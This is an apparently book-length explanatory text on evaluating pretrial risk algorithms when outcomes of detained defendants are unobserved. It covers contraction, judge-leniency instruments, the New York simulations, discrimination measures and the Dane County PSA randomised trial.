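Judges disagree about whom to release, and many courts assign cases based on factors that have little to do with the defendant, such as which judge is on duty that day. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants. Lenient judges release people similar to those whom strict judges jail, and the court knows whether the people released came back to court.

Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, give three conditions for the assigned judge to be a valid instrument. First, judges must release people with the same recorded features at different rates. Second, among defendants with the same recorded features, assignment must be unrelated to their risk and to anything unrecorded that affects it. Third, the judge must affect the recorded outcome only through the decision to release or detain. Random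 assignment ensures the second condition but not the third. For example, if a lenient judge also orders supervision for the people she releases, they may behave differently than if another judge had released them.

Suppose a court gives two judges 1,000 defendants each, at random.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released | 900 | 700 |
| Missed a hearing | 180 | 120 |

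The strict judge jailed 200 more people and had 60 fewer missed hearings. A score might have prevented more by choosing a different 200.

### Contraction, step by step

*Contraction*, the method proposed in *The Selective Labels Problem*, tests this by starting with the lenient judge's decisions and adding detentions in the order that the score recommends. Suppose the score ranks the 900 people the lenient judge released as follows:

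| Position in the score's ranking | Released by the lenient judge | Missed a hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Next 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Next 300 | 300 | 60 |
| Safest 400 | 400 | 30 |

The analyst then proceeds like this:

1. Choose the release rate to match, here the strict judge's 70%.
2. Work out how many more people the lenient judge would have had to jail. With N defendants, R of them released, and a target release rate r, the number is (1 − r)·N − (N − R). Here it is 300 − 100 = 200.
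3. Remove that many released defendants from the top of the ranking, as if the judge had jailed them.
4. Count the missed hearings among the people who remain, and divide by the whole caseload.

Jailing the riskiest 200 prevents 90 missed hearings and leaves 90, or 9% of the caseload, compared with the strict judge's 12%. Alternatively, the court could match the strict judge's 120 missed hearings by jailing 125 more people instead of 200.

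The calculation uses only recorded outcomes. The removed defendants were actually released, so the analyst knows what they did, and detaining them would have prevented any failures to appear in court. The method therefore works even when judges rely on unrecorded information.

However, it can only add detentions. It cannot evaluate a rule that releases 95% of defendants, because no judge in the example released that many. It also doesn't quite test the score alone, because the 9% result comes from a combined rule in which the lenient judge jails 100 people by her own judgement and the score is used to choose the next 200. Suppose a rule based only on the score would have released 40 of her 100 detainees. To keep the release rate at 70%, it would have had to jail 40 more of the people she released, taken from the third row of the table. There would then be 82 missed hearings among her remaining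 releases, and the 40 released detainees could add between 0 and 40 more. The true total for the score alone could therefore be between 82 and 122, and the upper end is slightly worse than the strict judge's 120.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* makes the general point that contraction reports only one value from the range that the data allow. The range is narrow when the most lenient judge jails few people or when the score also rates the people she jails as high risk.

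Contraction also needs large caseloads. With 1,000 defendants per judge, the difference of 30 missed hearings has a standard error of about 14, so chance could explain much of it. If the lenient judge releases more people because she handles minor charges, the method will wrongly attribute the effect of her safer caseload to the score.

### From differences between judges to baseline risk

Contraction compares decisions, but it does not estimate how risky the detained people were. The lenient judge's records put the baseline risk of all defendants between 18% and 28%, using the worst-case bounds described earlier. Chen, Li and Mao give a formula that can narrow this to a single figure. With J for the assigned judge, it is

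E[Y(0)|X] = Cov((1 − D)·Y, J | X) / Cov(1 − D, J | X)

With two judges, this is the difference in missed hearings per defendant divided by the difference in release rates:

(18% − 12%) / (90% − 70%) = 30%

That cannot be right, because 30% exceeds the upper bound of 28%. The formula requires that, among people with the same recorded features, changing the judge alters the chance of release by an amount unrelated to risk. But these judges disagree mainly about risky defendants. If the lenient judge released everyone the strict judge would have, 30% is the rate among the 200 people they disagree about, who do not represent everyone. Chen, Li and Mao consider the formula's requirement too strong for many uses and derive bounds for cases where it fails.

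Another approach is to extrapolate to a judge who releases everyone. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) uses the near-random assignment of New York bail judges to make this estimate. In the example, 17.1% of the people the strict judge released missed a hearing, compared with 20% of those the lenient judge released. A straight line through these two figures, plotted against the judges' release rates, reaches 21.4% at a release rate of 100%. This implies that 34 of the lenient judge's 100 detainees would have missed a hearing if released.

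The result depends on the shape of the line. If half of the last 100 people would have missed a hearing, a much higher rate than the trend predicts, the baseline risk is 23%. The change is small because the lenient judge already released 90% of defendants. In a court whose most lenient judge released 60%, the same method would be mostly guesswork.

### The New York City simulations

In 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues applied these ideas to about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released roughly 74% of them, and about 15% of those released failed to appear. State law at the time required judges to consider only the risk of failing to appear, so failure to appear is the study's main outcome, although its headline results refer to "crime". The algorithm combined many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It used the current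 charge, past record and age, but not race.

Judges released 48.5% of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

For the contraction test, Kleinberg and colleagues sorted judges into five groups by leniency and compared judges who worked in the same courthouse at similar times. They started with the defendants released by the most lenient group and compared the other groups with that group.

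| | Second most lenient fifth | Strictest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Additional defendants jailed by the judges | 6.6 points | 22.3 points |
| Resulting fall in failures to appear | 9.9% | 30.7% |
| Additional jailing the algorithm needed for the same fall | 2.8 points | 11.2 points |
| Fall if the algorithm jailed as many as the judges | 20.1% | 49.8% |

The strictest judges could therefore have had the same effect with about half as many additional detentions. Some of the additional defendants they jailed were low-risk, while they continued to release others who were high-risk, so they had not simply set a lower threshold for jail.

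The best-known figures come from a different exercise, which replaced the judges' decisions with the algorithm's. When the algorithm jailed the same share of defendants as the judges had, failures to appear fell by 24.7%, from about 11.3% of all defendants to 8.5%. When the failure rate was held constant instead, the number of people jailed fell by 41.9%.

This simulation rests on more assumptions than the contraction test. Its rule releases some defendants whom judges jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate their outcomes from those of released defendants with similar recorded features. They also examined how much the gain would shrink if jailed defendants were riskier than their recorded features indicated. The simulation's estimate of how many people a city could safely release is therefore less reliable than the contraction test's evidence that an algorithm could choose additional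 detainees better than the judges did.

### Judges with other aims

A judge who releases a high-risk defendant may have judged the risk correctly but care more about preventing violence than missed hearings, or be reluctant to jail someone who would lose a job. An algorithm that predicts only missed hearings will look better than such a judge because it is designed for a narrower goal. Kleinberg and colleagues call this *omitted-payoff bias*.

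Their first reply is that the simulated rule also reduced every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, so judges could not have been trading more missed hearings for less violence. Failures to appear still fell by about 23% when they required that Black or Hispanic defendants make up no larger a share of the jail population than under the judges' decisions. They also trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions, and found that its ranking of defendants did better than the judges. The model would have copied any consistent concern for some other goal, so this result suggests that some of the judges' errors came from inconsistency.

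These replies cover the aims that the data can represent, but they barely address concerns missing from New York's records, such as a defendant's children or health, which a judge might weigh heavily in a few cases.

Ashesh Rambachan (2024) addressed the same problem with a test that allows judges a wide range of aims. The analyst first decides which features may affect how much a judge minds each kind of error. The remaining features may influence the judge only as evidence of risk. The analyst then checks for decisions that no aims within those limits could explain.

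Suppose a judge sees two groups of defendants who face the same charge and differ only in how many past hearings they have missed. She releases 200 people with several past misses, and 45% of them miss a hearing. She jails 200 people with none. The records of more lenient judges, who received similar cases at random, imply that at most 30% of the jailed group would have missed a hearing. If she had jailed the first group and released the second, she would have jailed the same number of people and had at least 30 fewer missed hearings. Past misses are supposed to matter only as a sign of risk, so her strictness cannot explain the choice.

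If the upper bound for the second group had been 60%, the test would have found no mistake even if the judge had made one, so it gives only a minimum. Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the New York judges make systematic prediction mistakes, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The key assumption is that some features, such as past missed court dates, affect a judge's decision only through risk. If a judge jails people with missed court dates less readily for another reason, the test will classify her preference as a mistake.

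### From a simulation to a courtroom

Another objection to the New York figures is that nobody had used the simulated rule. The algorithm makes the decisions in the simulation, but a judge in court may ignore its output. Defendants and lawyers might also respond to a new rule. Kleinberg and colleagues fairly describe their results as potential gains, since they estimate how much better the choices could be with the same information, but not how much of that improvement would remain once judges were involved. New York later got its own algorithm, and Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) acknowledge support from the Criminal Justice Agency, a non-profit organisation, for building it.

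Recommendations can also affect judges in ways that a simulation of better predictions would not capture. Albright (2024) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 50% in relative terms, such as from 20% of cases to 30%.

Albright argues that this happens because the recommendation protects a judge's reputation. A judge who releases someone on her own initiative takes the blame if that person commits a violent crime, but she can point to a lenient recommendation if there is one. The same prediction without an explicit recommendation might therefore change fewer decisions. Judges also varied in how closely they followed the recommendations, so a tool's effect in one court may not carry over to another.

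### Judges who override a score

A judge who departs from an algorithm's bail recommendation may be acting on information that the algorithm didn't have, or making the kind of mistake that it was meant to prevent. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) measured which was more common in a US court where judges see the recommendation and make the final decision.

They compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose one judge releases 80% of her defendants, and 14% of her caseload commits misconduct, meaning a missed hearing or a new offence. If following the algorithm at the same release rate would have led to 12%, her overrides made her decisions less accurate. Another judge releases 90% and has a misconduct rate of 16%, but following the algorithm would have led to 17% with the same share released. The second judge has more misconduct but makes better choices. Without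 matching release rates, an analyst would confuse a judge's accuracy with a preference for releasing more or fewer people.

The algorithm's rate is not on record, because the algorithm would release some people whom the judge jailed. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimate it by comparing judges who were assigned cases almost at random, extrapolating where necessary. Their result therefore depends on the extrapolation and on the assignment being close to random.

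They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Those judges appeared to make more use of relevant private information and to react less to dramatic events.

This finding affects how plausible exchangeability is. If most judges' overrides are close to random with respect to risk, the unrecorded reasons behind them may not bias a counterfactual model much. But the skilled 10% jail people who are riskier than their files suggest, so a model trained on the people they release will underestimate risk. An analyst could check for this by fitting a separate model for each group of judges, using the defendants they released, and comparing the estimates for similar defendants. The finding comes from one court, though, and judges elsewhere may use what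 they see at a hearing more or less skilfully.

### Discrimination by judges and by algorithms

If judges release 80% of white defendants and 71% of Black defendants, the gap might reflect discrimination, a difference in risk, or both. To separate the two causes, an analyst would compare defendants of different races who have the same Y(0), the outcome if released, but Y(0) is unknown for anyone in jail.

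Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) showed that the analyst needs only the average baseline risk of each group.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released and missed a hearing | 120 | 150 |
| Released and attended | 680 | 560 |
| Would miss a hearing if released (estimated) | 200 | 300 |
| Would attend if released (estimated) | 800 | 700 |
| Release rate among those who would miss | 60% | 50% |
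| Release rate among those who would attend | 85% | 80% |

The first two rows come from the court's records. The next two come from extrapolating each group's misconduct to a release rate of 100%, as in the earlier example. The release gap is 10 points among people who would miss a hearing and 5 points among those who would attend. Since a quarter of defendants would miss a hearing, the average gap between people with the same Y(0) is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 5 = 6.25 points, or about two-thirds of the overall gap of 9 points.

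The split is sensitive to the extrapolation. If 250 rather than 300 Black defendants would miss a hearing, the average gap rises to 8 points.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull studied about 595,000 New York City cases and attributed roughly two-thirds of the racial difference in release rates to unequal treatment of people with the same misconduct potential. Their measure includes disparities from any source, even those that could arise when a judge applies one threshold to accurate estimates of risk, for the reasons Corbett-Davies and Goel give in their criticism of equal error rates. By also modeling how judges decide, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found evidence of both racial bias and *statistical discrimination*, in which a judge uses race as a clue to risk.

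They then applied the same measure to algorithms, and found that a sophisticated model of New York defendants discriminated against Black people even though its training data did not include race. Arnold and colleagues explained in 2024 that this happens because the inputs differ by race even among people with the same misconduct potential. If police arrest Black people more readily, for instance, a Black defendant who would return to court may have more past arrests than a white defendant who would also return, and the algorithm will give the Black defendant a higher score.

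For an algorithm that adds up weighted inputs, the arithmetic is simple. If input k has weight bₖ, and its average differs by gₖ(y) between the races among people with Y(0) = y, then the average difference in scores among those people is

Σ bₖ · gₖ(y)

Suppose each past arrest adds 4 points to the score. If Black defendants who would attend court average 3 past arrests, and white defendants who would attend average 2, past arrests alone create a 4-point gap between people who would behave the same way. Arnold and colleagues use the judge assignments to estimate such differences, then remove the differences from the inputs.

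The new algorithms eliminated the measured discrimination and were more accurate than the old ones. The gain in accuracy came from correcting for the missing outcomes of detained defendants, so it does not contradict the finding that equalizing error rates usually reduces accuracy when the predictions are already good. But the correction cannot fix a biased outcome measure, such as rearrests that partly reflect heavier policing.

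### Five ways to fill in the missing outcomes

Many developers have no information on judge assignment and simply decide how to treat detained defendants in the training data. Steging and Zbiegień tested how much this choice matters. They use the term *label indeterminacy* for cases in which an intervention has made the recorded outcome an unreliable guide to what the defendant would have done, and they compared five treatments:

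- keep the recorded outcome, which is nearly always an appearance;
- record every detained defendant as a failure to appear;
- leave the detained defendants out;
- leave them out, and give more weight to released defendants of the kinds that courts usually detain;
- give each detained defendant an outcome based on the 52 most similar released ones.

In the earlier example of 1,000 identical files, the first two treatments give risks of 14% and 44%, the ends of the worst-case range. Steging and Zbiegień suggest using them as bounds in a sensitivity test. Leaving out the detained defendants gives 20%, with or without the weights, because the files are identical. The last treatment also gives 20% if it assigns detained defendants outcomes in the same proportions as similar released defendants. If it instead assigns them all the most common outcome, it counts them all as appearing in court and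 the estimate is 14%.

Steging and Zbiegień trained three kinds of model with each treatment, on cases from January 2016 to June 2020. Only 3.8% of defendants had failed to appear, so the researchers built training sets with equal numbers of failures and appearances. A prediction of 50% from these models therefore does not mean a 50% chance of missing court. The table gives the accuracy of one model, which combines decision trees much as the New York algorithm does. Accuracy here is the correlation between predictions and recorded outcomes, scaled so that 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect.

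| Treatment of detained defendants | Accuracy where the outcome is reliable | Accuracy where it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the recorded outcome | 10.61 | 2.78 |
| Record as failures to appear | 10.56 | 1.52 |
| Leave out | 11.41 | 1.23 |
| Leave out and reweight | 11.45 | 1.15 |
| Copy similar released defendants | 10.99 | 1.59 |

All the models were weak, and where the outcomes are reliable, the treatments differ little in accuracy. Keeping the recorded outcomes scores best in the last column only because the test uses those same outcomes. The test would penalize a model for correctly identifying a jailed defendant as likely to flee, because the defendant is recorded as not having fled.

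The predictions differed much more. Changing the treatment usually shifted them further than changing the kind of model did, and individual defendants received noticeably different scores. Reweighting, however, made almost no difference compared with leaving out the detained defendants. Coston and colleagues had found the same for child welfare calls. The treatments also changed which features the model relied on. The leading charge and the type of attorney were among the top three under every treatment, but only nine features were in the top fifteen under all five.

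Steging and Zbiegień had to judge which outcomes to distrust. They treated a case as indeterminate if the judge had set bail and the defendant had not paid it in full, since 99.3% of these defendants appeared, mostly from jail. They did the same for terminated bonds, a category that covers dismissed, resolved and transferred cases. But about 6% of defendants with terminated bonds failed to appear, a higher rate than in the data as a whole, which suggests that many were free for at least part of the time. Leaving these cases out probably discards some genuine outcomes, and recording them as failures would misclassify many real appearances.

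Each treatment also has legal consequences. A developer who keeps the recorded outcomes treats attendance enforced by jail as a sign of reliability. If the developer instead records detention as failure, the model learns to repeat past judges' decisions. If judges then follow its scores, the new detentions will enter the next training set as more failures. Chen, Li and Mao describe a milder version that fills in the bad outcome only where several decision-makers would consistently have refused release. This limits the damage from one judge's error but not from a belief that all the judges share.

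A defendant would also find it hard to challenge a score built on such data. Even if she can prove that she attended a hearing her record lists as missed, she cannot show that hundreds of other people, whom the developer recorded as failures because a judge had jailed them, would have come back to court.

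## Pretrial release: randomised trials of giving judges a score

The New York simulations did not show how real judges would use a score. The most direct way to find out is a trial that randomises which cases come with one. Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab ran such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). As far as the researchers knew, it was the first real-world randomised trial of an algorithmic score's effect on judges.

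### The Public Safety Assessment

Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid researchers to build the PSA in a project that ended in 2013. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the developers wanted a tool that needed no interview with the defendant and worked anywhere in the United States. The PSA's nine inputs are the defendant's age and eight items from the current charge and criminal record, and they do not include race or gender.

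Each input earns points, which staff convert into two scores from 1 to 6. One ranks the risk of failing to appear in court, and the other the risk of an arrest or citation for a new crime. A yes-or-no flag marks a raised risk of arrest for a violent crime. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that the developers apparently estimated the weights by logistic regression and rounded them to whole numbers.

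The recommendation comes from a Decision Making Framework, which each jurisdiction writes for itself. The framework combines the scores with local law, policy and resources to recommend bail or release, and often a level of supervision. A defendant therefore gets the same scores in every county but may get different recommendations, and the judge can reject whichever one the framework gives.

The PSA predicts what a defendant will do *if released*, so release is the baseline decision. Its developers used past records of criminal history, new crimes and missed hearings. They had to learn about the risk of release from people whom courts had released, some of them presumably under supervision or after paying bail. The scores may therefore reflect risk under those conditions rather than the risk of release without conditions.

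In June 2026, Imai and colleagues reported that dozens of US jurisdictions were giving judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Some check how well it predicts locally, as in Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*. Dane County decided to use the PSA routinely before it had the results of its own trial. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that the county would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from January 2020, four years before the trial's final report.

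### What randomising the score reveals

Dane County's court numbered cases in the order they arrived. In even-numbered cases, staff gave the judicial officer, called a commissioner, a printout with the scores, the inputs and the recommendation. In odd-numbered cases, the commissioner decided without the printout. Prosecutors could not steer a case into either group, because only the clerk who assigned the numbers knew which was next. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up.

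The commissioner chose between a *signature bond* (D = 0), which lets the defendant go on a promise to return, and cash bail (D = 1). As with the Utah rulings described earlier, neither decision determines whether the defendant goes home. In the group without scores, 58 of the 238 defendants given cash bail later missed a hearing, so at least that many got out.

Because the groups differ only by chance, comparing them shows the printout's effect on commissioners' decisions and on defendants' later behaviour. The comparison does not require exchangeability, since it does not depend on why commissioners chose bail in particular cases. But the trial does not show Y(0) for anyone who received cash bail. It also cannot show what a commissioner who saw the printout would have decided in the same case without it.

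### Decisions moved a little

The first full statistical analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, used interim data on 1,891 first arrests, followed for one year.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bail up to $1,000 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Higher cash bail | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Missed a hearing | 29.3% | 29.7% |
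| New crime on record | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime on record | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Chance could easily account for any of these differences. But changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the averages. In a slightly larger set of interim cases, Greiner and colleagues found that commissioners with the printout tended to be a little more lenient towards low-scoring defendants and a little stricter towards high-scoring ones. The printout had a stronger effect on consistency, as the type and amount of bail varied less from case to case when commissioners had it.

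The complete trial confirmed the shift. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report, for example, that 45% of defendants who scored 5 for new crime received signature bonds with the printout, compared with 58% without it. Most of the others moved to cash bail of $500 or less.

Giving commissioners the printout did not detectably change outcomes. In the complete data, 28% of defendants whose commissioner had the printout were arrested or cited for a new crime, compared with 27% of the rest. Danser and colleagues also found no significant difference in violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness, and concluded that the PSA "simply had no effect". That is somewhat too strong, because the trial rules out a large benefit but not a small benefit or a small harm. The interim data covered around 40%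 of the trial, which implies roughly 5,000 cases in all. With that many, the 95% confidence interval for the change in new crime runs from about 1.5 percentage points lower to 3.5 points higher.

### Which defendants the score affected

A helpful score would make commissioners stricter with people whom bail would stop from missing court, and more lenient with people who would come back anyway. To look for this pattern, the interim analysis divided defendants into principal strata, using three decisions instead of two. For missed hearings, it estimated these shares:

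| Stratum | Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Attends with a signature bond | 67% |
| Easily preventable | Attends only with some cash bail | 6% |
| Preventable | Attends only with bail above $1,000 | 7% |
| Risky | Misses a hearing whatever the bail | 20% |

For missed hearings and new crimes, the score had little overall effect on decisions in any stratum. There was weak evidence that it made commissioners more lenient with women at every level of risk and, for violent crime, stricter with men outside the safe stratum. The score therefore seemed to widen an existing gap between the sexes, while the gap between white and non-white men hardly changed.

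These estimates need exchangeability, unlike the simple comparison of groups. Commissioners sometimes heard about a defendant's job, family or years in the county, which the researchers had no record of. To allow for this, they assumed a correlation of up to 0.3 between unrecorded influences on the decision and unrecorded influences on risk. Most of the results held, although those for women became very uncertain.

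A rougher calculation relies less on exchangeability. If bail never causes a missed hearing and the printout affects behaviour only through bail, then

change in missed hearings = −(share preventable) × (change in the share of them given enough bail)

The rate of missed hearings was 0.5 percentage points higher with the score. The two middle rows of the table imply that bail could prevent a missed hearing for 13% of defendants. If so, the share of these defendants who received enough bail was about 3.7 points lower with the score, but the confidence interval runs from 35 points lower to 28 points higher. Because bail could affect so few defendants, the interim outcomes give little indication of whether the score helped commissioners identify them.

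### Comparing error rates that nobody can calculate

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, take a different route that avoids exchangeability. They judge each decision against Y(0) alone. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then misses a hearing. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have attended with a signature bond. Both are counted as shares of all cases, and the overall error is

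error = FN + ℓ · FP

where ℓ is the cost of a false positive relative to a false negative. With ℓ = 1, this is the share of wrong decisions.

The records show the false negatives but not the false positives, because nobody knows what the defendants given cash bail would have done without it. Among the 943 cases without a score, 218 defendants received a signature bond and missed a hearing, and 238 received cash bail. The commissioners were therefore wrong in at least 218 and at most 456 of these cases, or 23% to 48%. In the cases with a score, the range is 23% to 49%.

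The *difference* between the two error rates is nevertheless identified. Randomisation ensures that, apart from chance, the same share of each group would attend with a signature bond. Every such person received either a signature bond, which makes a true negative (TN), or cash bail, which makes a false positive:

TN(without) + FP(without) = TN(with) + FP(with)

Rearranging gives

FP(with) − FP(without) = TN(without) − TN(with)

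The right-hand side is on record. Without the score, 487 of 943 defendants (51.6%) received a signature bond and attended; with it, 484 of 948 (51.1%) did. Unnecessary bail therefore rose by 0.6 points. False negatives rose by 0.2 points, so the overall error rose by 0.8. The same arithmetic works for the other outcomes, and the interim counts give these results:

| Outcome | Change in false negatives | Change in false positives | Change in all errors | 95% interval for all errors |
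|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed hearing | +0.2 points | +0.6 | +0.8 | −7 to +8 |
| New crime | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.7 | −9 to +6 |
| New violent crime | +0.8 | +1.2 | +2.0 | −3 to +7 |

D'Amour shows that the change in overall error can be calculated from the two figures used in contraction, the release rate and the share of the caseload who were released and failed. It equals (1 + ℓ) times the change in that failure share, minus ℓ times the change in the release rate. A court that already tracks both figures in a randomised trial needs only to choose ℓ, which is how bad an unnecessary bail order is compared with a missed hearing.

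An earlier, longer version of the paper by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) gives more detailed results. It uses updated outcome data, in which only 18% of defendants missed a hearing, and adjusts for defendants' characteristics. It finds no significant effect of the score on any kind of error for any of the three outcomes. Ben-Michael and colleagues call these estimates relatively precise. The unadjusted intervals above are less reassuring, because they are compatible with the score preventing or causing several mistakes in every hundred cases.

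### Letting the score decide alone

Nobody in Dane County let the PSA make the decision, but researchers can calculate what it would have recommended in every case. Without the printout, commissioners' decisions compared with its recommendations as follows:

| | PSA recommends signature bond | PSA recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner gives signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Commissioner sets cash bail | 89 | 149 |

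Only the disagreements affect the comparison. The 195 defendants in the top right received signature bonds, so the records show whether they returned to court. Suppose 45 of them missed a hearing. The PSA would then have been right about those 45 and wrong about the other 150, making 105 more mistakes than the commissioners in this group.

For the 89 people in the bottom left, Y(0) is unknown. If all of them would have attended with a signature bond, the gap between the PSA and the commissioners shrinks by 89 mistakes; if none would have, it grows by 89. The PSA therefore makes between 16 and 194 more mistakes than the commissioners, or 1.7 to 20.6 percentage points more. The whole range is above zero, so in this example the commissioners do better whatever the missing outcomes are. If 60 of the 195 had missed a hearing, the range would have included zero.

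With data from one group, the width of the range is

(1 + ℓ) · P(commissioner sets bail, PSA recommends signature bond)

which is 2 × 9.4 = 18.9 points here. The trial's second group helps to narrow it. Commissioners who saw the printout set bail against a recommendation of a signature bond in only 7.4% of cases, which would give a width of about 15 points. An analyst can take each part of the calculation from whichever group narrows the range more.

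In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the commissioners for all three outcomes, without significantly changing the number of false negatives. Its overall error rate was significantly higher for violent crime. For missed hearings, the commissioners were clearly better only if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below these thresholds, the comparison was inconclusive. The PSA alone was never clearly better, even when the researchers treated a false positive as one hundredth as bad as a false negative.

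Much of this difference may come from the PSA's strictness. It recommended cash bail for 36% of the defendants in the table, while the commissioners set it for 25%. A stricter rule will usually produce more false positives even if it ranks defendants well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang avoided this problem by comparing each judge with an algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation as the county's framework issued it. Their result is a good reason not to follow that recommendation automatically, but the same scores with a higher cut-off for bail might have done better.

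They also looked for cases in which a commissioner should see the score. For new crime, the best rule they found would show the score only when both six-point scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on. That rule would lower the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing the score.

The method can assess any rule that an analyst can apply to past cases, including one written after the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Llama 3 was also harsher than the commissioners and set unnecessary bail more often. The test used one prompt and a model that others have since far surpassed, so it is weak evidence about current systems. A better model would still have had only the same few facts to work with.

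### Why better information might not change outcomes

Danser and colleagues offer two best guesses about why outcomes did not change. The first is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, the rate of missed hearings rose only modestly with the score.

This evidence has the usual weakness of tests on observed outcomes, since the commissioners' use of bail may have flattened the relationship even if the score ranked baseline risk well. Other evidence suggests that such tools are only moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, that found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73.

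The second explanation is that bail made little difference. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave after a more lenient decision but not after a stricter one, while the other 95% would behave the same way after either. Suppose the printout raised the use of cash bail by 13 percentage points among defendants with a score of 5, and judges were no more likely to impose the extra bail on the 5% than on anyone else. New crime among defendants with that score would fall by 0.13 × 5% = 0.65 percentage points, too little for the trial to detect. The 5% is an estimate of the size of a principal stratum, which requires assumptions beyond the trial's randomisation. If it is roughly right, even a perfect prediction of baseline risk would have left most outcomes unchanged.

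### Weak points in the design

The same commissioners decided cases with and without the printout, and they had used it for about a month before the trial began. If they learned from it which facts to weigh, and applied the lesson to cases without a printout, the trial would understate the printout's effect. The interim analysis found no sign that commissioners' decisions depended on how many of the previous hearing day's cases had come with a score (p = 0.71). But the test had an 80% chance of detecting such an influence only if that influence multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7. It also measured short-term influence, so it would miss a habit formed over months. Assigning the score by court rather than by case would avoid the problem, but would require many courts.

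Another problem is that the equation identifying the change in false positives assumes that the printout affects defendants only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. But the framework also recommends a level of supervision, and commissioners could order drug tests or regular check-ins. If the printout led them to supervise more of the people they released, Y(0) would mean different things in the two groups, and the two sides of the equation might not be equal. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* acknowledges this possibility but leaves supervision out of the analysis. The lawyers on both sides could also see the printout, and a defendant who heard about a high score from a lawyer might have behaved differently.

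In these data, a new crime means an arrest or citation, so crimes that the police never solve are missing, and some people are counted for things they did not do. Uneven policing, which distorts risk scores, can also make commissioners seem to have wrongly released more people from heavily policed neighbourhoods. Randomisation spreads this problem evenly between the two groups, so the problem distorts the overall comparison only a little. It has a greater effect on comparisons between races, and on the comparison with the PSA alone, because the PSA's inputs include past criminal records.

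The trial also covered only Dane County, which is fairly prosperous and has a large university, and whose commissioners were more lenient than the PSA recommended. In a similar trial in four Utah counties, judges were harsher than the PSA recommended, so following its recommendations would have reduced the use of bail rather than increased it.

### Other evidence on judges and scores

The small effects in Dane County are typical. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that algorithmic tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. They separate three questions that people tend to confuse: whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether a judge decides better with it. A tool can predict well, and better than a judge, without improving the judge's decisions.

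That helps to reconcile the Dane County trial with the New York simulations, in which an algorithm greatly outperformed judges. The New York algorithm was more complex than the PSA, and the simulation carried out its choices instead of offering them as advice. The simulation also treated jail as the alternative to release. Jail prevents nearly all missed hearings, whereas cash bail in Dane County apparently prevented few.

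Advice sometimes has a larger effect, as it did in the marginal bail cases that Albright studied. Whether that improves decisions depends on the advice. In experiments on legal judgements, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* found that when the AI was wrong, people judged more accurately if they gave their verdict before seeing its assessment. When the AI was right, seeing its assessment first helped in one experiment but made no significant difference in a larger one.

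A court could apply this by having judges make a provisional decision before seeing the score, as Boeken and colleagues propose for a different purpose. Researchers could then examine exactly which defendants the score had affected. However, a judge who expects advice may take less care over the provisional decision, so it might differ from the one they would make if no score were coming.

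## Whether risk without intervention is the right quantity to predict

A judge may know that a defendant has a 40% chance of a new arrest if released, but not whether cash bail would lower that chance, raise it or leave it unchanged. That also depends on E[Y(1)|X], the risk with the intervention. Researchers disagree about whether a score should account for this second risk.

### Reasons to predict baseline risk

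Some duties depend only on how much danger a person is in. A call screener who believes that a child is likely to be hurt has to send an investigator, even if past investigations of similar families achieved little. A score that ranked calls by the estimated effect of investigating would put such families near the bottom. The county's past failure to help would then become a reason not to investigate, when the county should instead look for a service that works.

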